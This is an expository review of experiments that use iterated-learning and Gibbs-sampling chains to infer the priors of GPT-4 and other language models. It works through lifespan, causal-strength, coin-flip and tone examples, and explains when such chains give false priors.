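Griffiths and Kalish point out that this is Gibbs sampling with two variables. The computer redraws the data given the hypothesis, and the responder redraws the hypothesis given the data. Both steps leave the joint distribution p(h) p(d | h) unchanged, and the hypotheses in that distribution follow the prior. Griffiths and Kalish also explain the convergence intuitively: the starting data are a single piece of information whose influence fades, while the prior affects every answer.

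For example, suppose a responder believes that half of all men live to 40 and half to 80. The computer draws each age uniformly between 0 and the current lifespan. Any particular age up to 40 is twice as likely under a lifespan of 40 as under one of 80, so the responder should answer 40 with probability 2/3 and 80 with probability 1/3. If the age is above 40, the responder should always answer 80. A chain at 40 therefore moves to 80 with probability 1/3. A chain at 80 draws an age of 40 or less half the time and then moves to 40 with probability 2/3, so its overall probability of moving is also 1/3. Because these probabilities are equal, the chain spends half its time at each lifespan, matching the prior.

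The method fails if the responder always gives the most probable answer. Such a responder answers 40 whenever the age is 40 or less, so once the chain reaches 40 it stays there. The recovered distribution is then all 40s, although the prior was even.

Griffiths and Kalish found that chains of such learners still favour hypotheses with high prior probability, but the proportions depend on other things. In one example, learners choose between two languages. If the languages agree on half of what people talk about and speakers make errors 5% of the time, the favoured language's final share under their formula is 95%, whether the learners' prior for it is 60% or 90%.

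### People predicting everyday quantities

Before the work on GPT-4, *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) ran this kind of chain with 35 people in Australia and the United States. Each person completed eight chains of 20 predictions, mixed together in random order. In one chain, they predicted a man's age at death from his current age. In others, they predicted the total earnings of films, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. Chains with different starting values stopped differing significantly after one to four predictions.

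The researchers compared the results with the real distributions of these quantities. Lifespans cluster around an average, whereas most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. The researchers predicted people's answers by assuming that each person used the real distribution as a prior and sampled from the posterior. The quantiles of the predicted and actual answers were closely related, with r² between 0.79 for film running times and 0.99 for film earnings.

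They also tested a rival theory, in which each person remembers only a couple of examples and answers with the smallest one that exceeds the number in the question. Someone who remembers relatives dying at 70 and 89 would soon answer 70 every time. People's answers instead kept rising with the number in the question, which counts against this theory. However, the answers of someone who always gave the median of the posterior would rise too.

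Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the prior and the response rule separately, since they infer both from the same judgments. If both were wrong, their errors would have to cancel out to reproduce the real distributions, which is unlikely for several quantities whose distributions have very different shapes. That makes the human result fairly convincing, at least for people who know roughly what the real distributions are.

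### The same quantities with GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 iterations for each task, at temperature 1, and used the answers from the final iteration to estimate the prior. They prompted GPT-4 to give only a single value. The model was gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, according to the version of the paper published in 2025. They also used a coin-flip task, whose result other researchers later challenged.

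The lifespan chains settled after about two iterations, but the chains for film earnings took about 11 and those for poems about 10, which leaves little margin in chains of 12. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, 2023) simulated people guessing the links in a network and found that convergence times can vary by orders of magnitude with the shape of the prior, which the experimenter doesn't know in advance.

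GPT-4's most common answers for six everyday quantities were close to people's. The largest difference was for pharaohs' reigns, where GPT-4 was more accurate. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) had found that people tend to overestimate how long pharaohs ruled. In that study, 35 students gave a median answer of 30 years for a typical reign.

All these comparisons between GPT-4 and people were visual, because the only human results Zhu and Griffiths had were published graphs. They could still have compared GPT-4's answers numerically with the real distributions, as Lewandowsky and colleagues did with people's answers. This would measure how accurate GPT-4's expectations are. It would also give some evidence about the method, since GPT-4 was probably trained on a lot of text about lifespans and films.

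In the published version, Zhu and Griffiths add that GPT-4's priors are often less variable than people's. GPT-4 may have narrower expectations, but it may also answer too decisively, which would narrow the recovered distribution just as a high choice sharpness would. The human results combine 35 people, so any disagreement among them widens the human distribution.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, repeated the lifespan chain on six other models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model's chains converged to similar distributions from different starting ages, so the result doesn't depend on one version of GPT-4 or one starting point. The convergence doesn't imply that the models choose their answers at random, though Cui and Yu interpret it as a sign that they do. In the example with lifespans of 40 and 80, the responder that always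 gives the most probable answer also ends up at the same place from every start.

The approach assumes that a language model answers approximately as a Bayesian reasoner would. To support this, Zhu and Griffiths cite *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which gives conditions under which a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly can work out a task from examples in its prompt, and tests the idea on small networks with synthetic text. The paper offers limited support because its main theorem concerns the most probable answer as the number of examples grows, while an iterated learning chain needs the right probability for every answer, often given only one number.

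### When the responder misunderstands the data

The proof also requires the responder to use the same likelihood as the experimenter. Bravo-Hermsdorff lists this among the assumptions of such experiments, and she told her participants how she had produced the incomplete networks they saw. Zhu and Griffiths don't explain in their lifespan prompt where the age comes from.

The computer draws an age uniformly between 1 and the last predicted lifespan. This follows Griffiths and Tenenbaum, who assumed that a chance meeting with a man is equally likely at any point in his life. If he lives to h, each possible age has probability 1/h. A young age is therefore evidence for a short life, because young years make up a larger share of a short life.

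But the prompt asks about a "random T-year-old man". A natural reading is that the man has survived to age T, so the age rules out shorter lifespans and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. On this reading, someone who believes that half of men live to 40 and half to 80 should answer 40 and 80 equally often for any age up to 40.

A chain at 40 then moves to 80 with probability 1/2. A chain at 80 draws an age of 40 or less half the time and then moves to 40 half the time, so it moves with probability 1/4. For moves in the two directions to balance, the chain must spend twice as long at 80 as at 40, so the even prior comes out as 1/3 for 40 and 2/3 for 80.

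| How the responder answers | Chance of moving from 40 to 80 | Chance of moving from 80 to 40 | Recovered shares of 40 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior, using the experimenter's likelihood | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Samples from the posterior, treating the age only as a lower bound | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Always gives the most probable answer, using the experimenter's likelihood | 0 | 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

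A responder that treats the age as a lower bound on the lifespan chooses among the lifespans that are still possible in proportion to p(h). A responder with a prior proportional to h·p(h) that uses the experimenter's likelihood of 1/h would give the same answers, because h and 1/h cancel. The chain therefore converges to h·p(h), and collecting more answers could not show which responder produced them.

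The chain recovers the distribution of lifespans among men alive now rather than among men at birth. If equal numbers of men with each lifespan are born every year, the men alive at any moment will include twice as many who die at 80 as who die at 40, because those who die at 80 live twice as long.

The error is small for realistic lifespans. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe lifespans as roughly Gaussian, with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 16. Multiplying that distribution by h raises the mean from 75 to about 78. The insurance question that people answered has the same ambiguity, so the human results may contain a similar error.

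Film earnings are much more sensitive to this mismatch. With the distribution that best fits real earnings, h·p(h) has no finite total, so a chain with the mismatch would drift towards ever larger amounts unless something capped it. GPT-4's film chains settled near people's most common answer, so the mismatch probably didn't affect them much. The film prompt also mentions not knowing how long the film has been showing, which makes it more natural to assume a random moment in its run.

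### Genes and proteins

The experiment on causes allowed a stronger test of whether the recovered prior is useful. GPT-4 read how many DNA fragments had an active gene in each of two samples of 16, one exposed to a protein and one not. It then estimated two causal strengths. The first, w₀, is the chance that the gene turns on without the protein. The second, w₁, is the chance that the protein turns on a gene that is off or turns off a gene that is on.

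When the protein turns genes on, the chance that a gene is active after exposure is 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁), because the gene stays off only if both causes fail. With w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7, this is 0.79. When the protein turns genes off, the chance is w₀(1 − w₁), or 0.09 with the same strengths. The computer applied these formulas to GPT-4's estimates to generate the next two samples.

Twenty-five chains started from each of four pairs of strengths. They settled by the seventh iteration for proteins that turn genes on and by the eighth for proteins that turn them off. The recovered priors looked much like those from an earlier experiment with people, who expected w₁ to be high but had no strong expectation about w₀. Results also looked similar to people's for four other stories about causes that make an effect more likely, including one about music that makes dogs wag their tails.

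Zhu and Griffiths then collected a separate set of judgments from GPT-4, using samples of 8, 16 or 32 fragments. They combined each of three priors with the data and compared the mean of each posterior with GPT-4's answers. The priors were the recovered one, a uniform one that treats all strengths as equally likely, and one from earlier research on people that favours a few strong causes. The table gives the correlations and the root-mean-squared errors, on a scale where 1 means 100 fragments in 100.

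| Prior | Correlation, turning genes on | Error, turning genes on | Correlation, turning genes off | Error, turning genes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Few strong causes | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Recovered from GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior had the highest correlation in both cases, but for proteins that turn genes on, it beat the uniform prior by only 0.01. For proteins that turn genes off, its correlation was clearly higher but its error was slightly larger. Even its best result was typically wrong by about 19 fragments in 100. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the chain captured something about GPT-4's answers that carries over to new samples, which is weaker than Zhu and Griffiths' conclusion that they recovered GPT-4's prior.

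The test also used the same story and questions as the chain. If GPT-4 tends to answer these questions with certain numbers, this would affect both sets of answers and could make the recovered prior look better than it is. Judgments about the same causes in a different format would have been a harder test.

Zhu and Griffiths didn't repeat the test for everyday quantities, reasoning that with a uniform likelihood the answers depend only on the prior. The test would still be possible in that case. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had already used the real distribution of lifespans to predict people's answers for five different ages, and a researcher could likewise use GPT-4's recovered prior to predict its answers for a new set of ages.

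### Superhuman AI, zero emissions and Mars

Finally, Zhu and Griffiths ran chains on three future events. The median answers from GPT-4 in 2024 were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. Direct questions about these events mostly produced apologies for being unable to predict them, or wide ranges such as 2040 to 2100. The prompts in the chains included an instruction to give a single year with no explanation, which may account for part of the difference.

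A chain needs data, and there are no data yet on future events such as a Mars colony, so the researchers paired each event with an earlier stage. They asked GPT-4 when humans might colonise Mars if they were able to colonise the Moon by year T. For AI, the earlier stage was human-level intelligence, and for emissions it was 100% renewable energy. After each answer, the computer drew a new T uniformly between 2024 and the predicted year.

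This treats the date of the first stage like the age of a man halfway through his life, but the comparison is weak. A man must pass through every age before he dies, whereas humans could settle on Mars without first settling on the Moon. Zero emissions don't require fully renewable energy either, since nuclear power could supply some of the energy. Even if the first stage comes first, there is little reason to think it is equally likely at any time between 2024 and the second. Human-level AI, for example, might arrive shortly before superhuman AI.

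GPT-4 could also easily answer the prompts without any view about when the event will happen. Suppose it assumes that superhuman AI will follow human-level AI by ten years, and adds ten to the year in the prompt. If one answer is x years after 2024, the next T is on average x/2 years after 2024, and the next answer is on average x/2 + 10 years after 2024. The average settles where x = x/2 + 10, which gives x = 20, or the year 2044. The median is about 2043.

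A fixed gap of nine and a half years would produce the reported median of 2042, and gaps of about 11 and 14 years would produce the other two medians. The answers would also form a plausible-looking distribution, with a standard deviation of about seven years for a ten-year gap, even though all the variation would come from the computer's random draws. With 2030 as the earliest possible year, each median would have been six years later.

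The medians alone don't show that GPT-4 answered this way. A Bayesian reasoner with a certain kind of prior would also add a constant to the year, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum show for the reigns of pharaohs. But the possibility that GPT-4 did so makes it hard to read the medians as its expectations about dates. Plotting each answer against the year in its prompt would show how far a fixed gap explains the answers, and changing the earliest year would show how much the medians depend on that year.

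Zhu and Griffiths suggest that priors recovered from language models could stand in for what people implicitly expect about such events. They cite a 2023 survey in which experts' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2047, five years later than GPT-4's median. The two dates are fairly close, but a rule of adding ten years would have come just as close.

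## A coin-flip experiment that can produce a false prior

Zhu and Griffiths also ran chains about coins, which gave a stranger result than the lifespan chains. They told GPT-4 how many of 10 coin flips had landed heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips of the same coin. They divided its answer by 100 to estimate θ, the coin's chance of landing heads, and used that estimate to simulate the next 10 flips. The chains started from θ = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. By the twelfth round, most of the estimates were close to 0 or 1.

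If this U-shaped distribution is GPT-4's prior, GPT-4 assigns most of the probability to coins that nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails. Zhu and Griffiths judged that it matched human priors, but neither of their human comparisons involved coins. One was a set of chains in which people estimated how often each of two words named an object. The other was the distribution of phrases describing probabilities in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Unlike with genes and proteins, they didn't test the recovered prior on new judgments, because the prior has little effect on any single answer about a proportion.

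### A responder that copies the proportion

Cui and Yu showed that a model could produce the same U shape with no prior. Suppose the model always reports the proportion it has just seen, so that 3 heads in 10 lead it to predict 30 in 100. The computer then flips a coin with θ = 0.3 ten times, which might give 4 heads, and the model predicts 40. If all ten flips come up heads, the model predicts 100, the next ten flips are all heads, and the chain can't leave that state. The same thing happens at 0 heads. Every other state has some chance of leading to one of these two, so every chain eventually gets stuck at all heads or all tails.

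The starting point determines how many chains stop at each end. A coin with θ = 0.3 gives 3 heads in 10 on average, so the average number of heads across many chains that start there stays at 3. Once all the chains have stopped, an average of 3 means that 30% of them are at 10 heads and 70% are at 0.

We can also work out how quickly the chains spread apart. The quantity θ(1 − θ) is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero at both ends. If θ' is the proportion of heads in the next N flips, its mean is θ and its variance is θ(1 − θ)/N. Writing E for the average over those flips,

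E[θ'(1 − θ')] = θ − θ² − θ(1 − θ)/N = (1 − 1/N) θ(1 − θ).

With N = 10, each round removes a tenth of what is left. After 12 rounds, 28% remains, and about two thirds of the chains from the three starting values would be at exactly 0 or 1. That would look much like GPT-4's result.

Zhu and Griffiths list the coin chains as converging after one round, but they also describe the answers as shifting gradually towards a U shape. They tested convergence in the causal chains with a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects shifts up or down. If they used the same test on the coins, it could easily have missed chains spreading apart around a constant average.

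### Varying the starting point

Cui and Yu proposed a test that starts chains from different numbers of heads and compares where they end. If a responder samples from its posterior, its chains eventually stop depending on where they started, whereas a copier's chains end at all heads more often when they start with more heads. Cui and Yu ran the test on six models with the same prompts, at temperature 1.

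| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Towards all tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A bell shape around half heads | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | A bell shape around half heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads | No |

GPT-4o mini failed the test. It behaved like the copier, and the share of its chains that ended at all heads rose with the starting number of heads, as the formula predicts. It was also the only model to produce the human-like, U-shaped prior, which did not appear in the two Claude models or Llama, all of which passed.

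GPT-4o passed the test but produced an absurd result. Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting 0 heads, so its chains could leave the all-tails end but not the all-heads end. They don't interpret the result as a belief about coins, and suggest that GPT-4o and Gemma may be close to deterministic except when the flips they are shown are all the same.

The six models don't include the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used, so the results show that their U shape could be an artefact, but not that it was one. All six date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models.

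### A responder that passes and still misleads

Cui and Yu acknowledge that a chain with a deterministic responder might stop depending on where it started, but argue that this usually indicates a real prior. Even when the responder has a real prior, the chain can return the wrong one.

Suppose a responder has a uniform prior, under which every value of θ is equally likely. After x heads in 10 flips, the mean of its posterior is (x + 1)/12. If it always reports this mean, it answers 11/12 after ten heads and 1/12 after none, so it never gets stuck. The difference between the averages of chains with different starts is multiplied by 10/12 each round, so about 11% of it remains after 12 rounds.

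Once the chain has settled, the average of θ is 1/2. Let V be its variance. The number of heads in the next ten flips then has variance 10(1/4 − V) + 100V, where the first term comes from the flips and the second from the variation in θ. Dividing by 12² has to give V again, so

V = (2.5 + 90V)/144, which gives V = 2.5/54 ≈ 0.046.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has a variance of 0.083. A researcher who assumed that the responder was sampling would infer a prior of roughly Beta(2.2, 2.2), a hump centred on fair coins. Beta distributions are a standard family for probabilities, in which equal parameters above 1 give a hump and equal parameters below 1 give a U.

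| What a responder with a uniform prior reports | Recovered distribution | Variance | Does it forget the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample from the posterior | Uniform | 0.083 | Yes |
| The posterior mean | A hump, roughly Beta(2.2, 2.2) | 0.046 | Yes |
| The most probable value | All heads or all tails | 0.25 from a start of 5 heads | No |

The responder in the last row is equivalent to the copier, because under a uniform prior the most probable θ is the observed proportion. A single prior can therefore produce a flat, humped or U-shaped distribution, depending on how the responder turns its posterior into an answer, and the starting-point test detects only the U-shaped one.

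Much of this theory is older than the experiments on language models. Griffiths and Kalish warned in 2007 about chains with several states that a chain enters but never leaves, which they called "sinks". In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) analysed learners who estimate how often people use each of two words and report the posterior mean. They showed that a chain of these learners is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift with mutation, in which chance changes the frequencies of two variants of a gene. The copier corresponds to drift without mutation, where one variant always takes over in the end.

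Reali and Griffiths also derived an approximate condition for the chain to produce a U-shaped distribution. With ten observations per round, both Beta parameters of the prior must be below about 0.56. The prior itself is U-shaped whenever both are below 1, so a prior that mildly favors biased coins can produce a hump-shaped distribution instead. By the same variance calculation as above, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior produces an almost uniform one.

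*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths) describes the opposite effect, in which a very small bias towards regularity grows as a language passes from one generation to the next. Non-Bayesian learners can also forget the start. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier work that found similar dynamics in them.

A responder that samples correctly can also fail the test if the chains are short. If its prior is the strongly U-shaped Beta(0.1, 0.1), its estimates stay so close to the observed proportions that the starting value's influence fades by only 2% per round. Chains that start at 0.3 would still average 0.34 after 12 rounds, compared with 0.30 for the copier. With about 33 chains per starting value, sampling error would hide that difference, so GPT-4's original chains were too short to show which kind of responder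 it was. Reducing the starting value's influence to 5% of its original size would take about 150 rounds.

### Are predictions from examples Bayesian?

The best evidence for the sampling interpretation is that all six models passed the test on lifespans. Cui and Yu point out that a model choosing the lifespan that makes the man's current age most likely would repeat the age, and none of the six did. But, as in the example with lifespans of 40 and 80, a responder can pass without choosing at random. The test is also easy to pass because the computer draws the next age from anywhere between 1 and the last answer, which by itself halves the influence of that answer on average.

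Defenders can also appeal to research on *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Besides the theory that Zhu and Griffiths cited, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models trained on mixtures of tasks behaved like Bayes-optimal learners in three settings. But the researchers trained those models on the tasks, and *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) argues that Bayesian prediction depends on the training environment and isn't inherent to such models.

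*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested off-the-shelf open models on coin flips. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Example flips had more effect than this stated bias. On sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through, the models' predictions resembled Bayesian updating with less weight on older flips.

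Gupta and colleagues call this discount slight, but each step multiplied a flip's weight by a factor that ranged from 0.91 down to 0.31. At 0.91, the latest flip carries about 9% of the total weight, and at 0.31 it carries 69%. Some discounting makes sense when the coin changes, but a model that relies mostly on the last flip estimates the coin's bias poorly.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a requirement called the *martingale property*. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian reasoner's predictions shouldn't change on average when it imagines more data. For example, someone with a uniform prior who has seen 3 heads in 4 flips gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If they imagine that flip landing heads, their predicted chance of heads on the following flip rises to 5/7, and if they imagine tails, it falls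 to 4/7. The weighted average is (2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7), which is 2/3 again.

Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin flips and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. In the shorter continuations, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common in the longer continuations. Most of the models tested on numbers from a Gaussian distribution also deviated from Bayesian behavior, as did both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

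The failures in short continuations are stronger evidence than those in long ones because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, small errors accumulate even in a model that is usually close to Bayesian. If the model had a 1% chance of a lapse at each flip, 63% of 100-flip continuations would contain at least one.

Later work mostly accepts the result but disputes how much it matters. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the Bayesian description as an approximation, and tries to improve it by making a model's output depend less on the order of its examples. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) agree that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that it reduces accuracy only slightly. After 256 binary observations, the prediction loss of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model,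 was only 0.02 bits per observation higher than that of a Bayesian reference.

Chlon and colleagues also compared Qwen's predictions with the copier's rule, which predicts the observed proportion. After four observations, Qwen's predictions were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to the observed proportion. This is evidence against pure copying, at least in the probabilities that Qwen gives to the next observation. But the gap fell to 0.007 bits after 16 observations and had vanished by 256. Much of the early gap probably arises because the copier's rule assigns zero probability to any outcome that hasn't occurred yet. The coin chains used ten flips per round, which is in the range where the two rules are becoming hard to distinguish.

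In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a different error in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. As the flips accumulated, the smaller models often kept their predictions too close to one half, while the larger ones often pushed them too far towards 0 or 1. A responder that overshot the observed proportion would drive an iterated learning chain to 0 or 1 even sooner than the copier would.

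These experiments are only indirect evidence about the coin chains, where sensitivity to order matters less because the prompt gives only the total numbers of heads and tails. The copier also has the martingale property. After 3 heads in 4 flips, it gives heads a probability of 3/4, and its average prediction after one imagined flip is (3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5), which is also 3/4. A model could therefore pass the martingale test and still produce a false prior.

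Accurate probabilities for the next flip wouldn't show that a model samples its answers either. The probability of heads is the posterior mean, which, as Samanta and colleagues point out, doesn't reveal the rest of the distribution. Iterated learning needs answers that vary as much as the posterior does, but asking for a prediction as a single value encourages the model to give its best guess. With a uniform prior and 3 heads in 10 flips, a sampling responder's predicted number of heads in 100 flips should average about 33, with a standard deviation of about 13. A responder that reports the posterior mean would answer 33 every time, and the copier would answer 30. As with the colour chains, asking the same question many times would distinguish these responders more directly than changing where a chain starts.

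## Chains in which the model supplies every step

In the coin and lifespan chains, the computer generated the data and GPT-4 supplied only the estimates. A model can also supply both steps of each round. Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (*Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, 2024) ran chains of this kind to compare how people and GPT-4 use tones such as "grateful" and "sarcastic".

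### Sentences and tones

In one step, the responder sees an adjective for a tone and writes a sentence in that tone. In the next, a responder sees only that sentence and names its tone with an adjective, which becomes the prompt for another sentence. Some people in pilot tests wrote sentences like "He felt apologetic", which mention a tone without having it, so the researchers added an instruction that explained the difference. The software also rejected sentences that contained a form of the tone word.

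Alternating between writing a sentence s in a given tone t and naming the tone of that sentence is Gibbs sampling with two variables. The model draws from p(s | t) when it writes a sentence and from p(t | s) when it names a tone. If both conditionals come from one joint distribution, each step leaves that distribution unchanged. A model's writing and labelling may not share a joint distribution. In that case the tones can still settle on stable frequencies, but how often each tone is paired with each sentence depends on whether the model last wrote a sentence or named a tone.

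Huang and colleagues ran 90 chains with people and 90 with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, at a temperature of 0.8. Each chain produced 50 sentences and 50 tones, which makes 4,500 of each per group. The human answers came from 955 native English speakers in the UK, who gave 10 to 12 answers each.

GPT-4 used far fewer tones than people did. It answered "excited" 24.7% of the time, "grateful" 10.8% and "concerned" 6.8%. People's most common answers were "grateful" at 4.0%, "excited" at 2.8% and "happy" at 2.6%. The entropy of the tones was 5.48 bits for people, equivalent to about 45 equally common tones, and 3.10 bits for GPT-4, equivalent to about nine.

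The design probably exaggerates this difference. The human sample pools hundreds of people who may describe the same sentence differently, while a single model produced the other sample, at a temperature that makes its most likely choices even more likely. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the temperature or the prompt.

GPT-4's chains may also have changed tone slowly. If GPT-4 labels its own excited sentences "excited" 95% of the time, a chain keeps that tone for 20 rounds on average, or 40% of its length. The researchers counted all 4,500 answers, including the earliest. To check reliability, they randomly split the answers into two halves, whose tone frequencies correlated at 0.91 for people and 0.87 for GPT-4. Both halves contain answers from the same chains, so these correlations don't show that the chains had settled.

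For a closer comparison, Huang and colleagues combined the 24 most common tones from each group into a list of 40, as only eight were common to both. They also picked 40 sentences at random from each group. GPT-4 and another 275 people then rated how strongly each of the 80 sentences expressed each of the 40 tones.

Human and GPT-4 ratings agreed closely for "joyful" and "pleased" (r = 0.89 for both), but much less for "proud" (0.30) and "apologetic" (0.46). Tones that were alike in people's ratings were usually alike in GPT-4's (r = 0.81). However, the human ratings for "grateful", "joyful" and "happy" were all closest to GPT-4's ratings for "pleased".

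These differences come from direct ratings, so they don't depend on the chains having converged. The chains supplied the tones and sentences to rate, which saved the researchers from writing a list that reflected their own assumptions.

### Redrawing one variable among many

Choi and colleagues extended this kind of chain to any number of variables, in an algorithm called Large Language Gibbs. One of their examples describes a cat by its breed, age, coat and daily hours of sleep. The computer picks one variable at random, such as the coat. It then writes a prompt that lists the other three with their current values, in random order, and ends with "Coat". The model completes the prompt, and software restricts the completion to valid values. The new coat replaces the old one, and the computer picks another variable.

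Shuffling the list matters because a model's answer can depend on the order of the information in its prompt. If a model gives a short coat a probability of 0.9 under half of the orders and 0.5 under the other half, the chain draws a short coat 70% of the time.

The chain has exactly one stationary distribution even if the model's answers about different variables are incompatible, as BERT's were. A language model gives every valid value some probability, however small, so the chain can move from any cat to any other in four steps by picking each variable once and drawing the required value. The chain is therefore irreducible. It is also aperiodic, because a redraw can return the current value.

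In principle, a researcher could compute the stationary distribution directly from the transition probabilities. But 64 true-or-false variables have about 18 billion billion combinations, so the only practical way to sample from the distribution is to run the chain, and the theorem doesn't limit how long it has to run.

Incompatibility affects what the distribution means. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026), which found incompatible predictions in all five models it tested, calls the stationary distribution "an emergent object" whose properties can't be inferred from the individual predictions alone. Takabatake and Akaho also point out that fixing some variables and running the chain on the rest gives a separate distribution for each question. In the example with dogs and cats, a chain with the noun fixed at "dogs" produces "bark" 90% of the time, but when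 both words can change, "bark" follows "dogs" only 70% of the time. A researcher with one question can ignore this, but answers to several questions may be inconsistent with each other.

Choi and colleagues' experiments also differed from their theory, which assumes that the computer picks each variable at random. By default, the experiments swept through all the variables in turn, which can lead to a different distribution.

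### When a single pass would be enough

A simpler way to sample a cat is to have the model write all four values in one pass, in a random order. Choi and colleagues proved that the chain settles on the same distribution as random-order generation under two conditions:

- The probability that the model gives to a list of the other variables' values doesn't depend on the order of the list.
- The probability of a complete set of values, averaged over all the orders that end with a particular variable, is the same whichever variable comes last.

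Under the first condition, the model's averaged answer about the coat is the correct conditional of the joint distribution the model generates when the coat comes last. Under the second, that joint distribution is the same whichever variable comes last. When both hold, every answer is a conditional of one joint distribution, so the Gibbs step leaves that distribution unchanged.

Choi and colleagues say that these conditions don't hold in general. For example, suppose that a model starts with "dogs" 80% of the time when it writes the noun first, and chooses evenly between "bark" and "purr" when it writes the verb first. As before, it chooses a verb that matches the noun 90% of the time, but it now chooses evenly between the nouns whatever the verb is. The second condition fails because the noun and verb match more often when the verb is written last. Random-order generation produces "dogs"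 in 65% of sentences, while the chain produces it in 50%. In the chain, the model always sees a verb before it chooses a noun, so its preference for starting with "dogs" has no effect.

This helps if the preference is a quirk of how the model begins a sentence, but hurts if dogs really are more common than cats in the text it learned from. The chain is useful only when the conditions fail, because otherwise a single pass would work just as well. But when they fail, no theorem guarantees that the chain's distribution is better. Choi and colleagues hypothesized that a model encodes its knowledge more faithfully in its answers about one variable given the others than in any single pass, and they tested this by experiment.

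### Choosing or betting

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can distort the probabilities with which it generates values. Choi and colleagues therefore tried two versions in which the model judges a value instead of generating it. In both, the computer draws a candidate for one variable, with every allowed value equally likely.

In *Barker Gibbs*, the model compares one variable's current value with a candidate and picks the more plausible one given the other variables. This applies Zhu and colleagues' two-option method to one variable at a time, and it needs the same calibrated choices.

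*Gambling Gibbs* replaces the choice with a bet. The computer draws a stake V at random between $0 and $100. The model can pay V for a bet that returns $100 if the candidate is the right option. If the model takes the bet, the chain moves to the candidate.

To see why this should give the Barker rule, let π be the model's probability that the candidate x' is right and the current value x is wrong. The expected profit is 100π − V, so a model that maximises profit bets whenever V is below 100π. Because every stake from 0 to 100 is equally likely, this happens with probability π. If the model's beliefs follow p, then

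π = p(x') / (p(x') + p(x)),

which is the Barker acceptance probability. For example, if the current strawberry is red, with probability 0.6, and the candidate is pink, with probability 0.3, then π is 1/3. The model should pay up to $33.33, and a third of the stakes are below that. The random stake supplies all the randomness, so the model can always give its most probable answer. It only has to judge correctly whether the stake is below the threshold.

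The derivation works if exactly one option is real and the model bets on which one. Choi and colleagues worded the bet this way in their causal experiments, but for random numbers they offered a bet that one option was "more plausible" than the other. Under a literal reading of that wording, a model that rates red as more common than pink should pay almost $100 to bet that red is more plausible, and nothing to bet on pink. Its chain would then move only to more probable values and end up at the peak of the distribution.

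They tested the variants on the uniform and Gaussian random-number tasks described earlier, where the basic chain had reduced Llama-3.1-8B's errors. The basic chain also helped OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, but it did not clearly help Llama sample from a mixture of two Gaussians. In these tests, the other numbers in the prompt contain no information about the next one, so a model that already drew numbers correctly would gain nothing from seeing them. Those numbers probably help by serving as examples.

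Gambling Gibbs failed on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which seemed to accept or reject candidates at random. Choi and colleagues suspect that models of this size are bad at gambles with numerical stakes. The Gaussian target can reveal such a failure, but a uniform target can't, because the candidates are already uniform and a chain that accepts them at random stays uniform.

A version of OLMo that writes out its reasoning produced numbers closer to a Gaussian, with little dependence between successive ones. In its published reasoning, it often worked out how probable each option was but didn't reliably turn this into the right threshold. In one example, the options were 0.55 and −1.97, and the stake for betting on 0.55 was $88.92. Under a standard Gaussian, 0.55 is about six times as probable as −1.97, so the Barker rule requires the model to refuse any stake above $86.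 The model bet anyway because 0.55 was more plausible, and betting was correct under the literal wording of the prompt.

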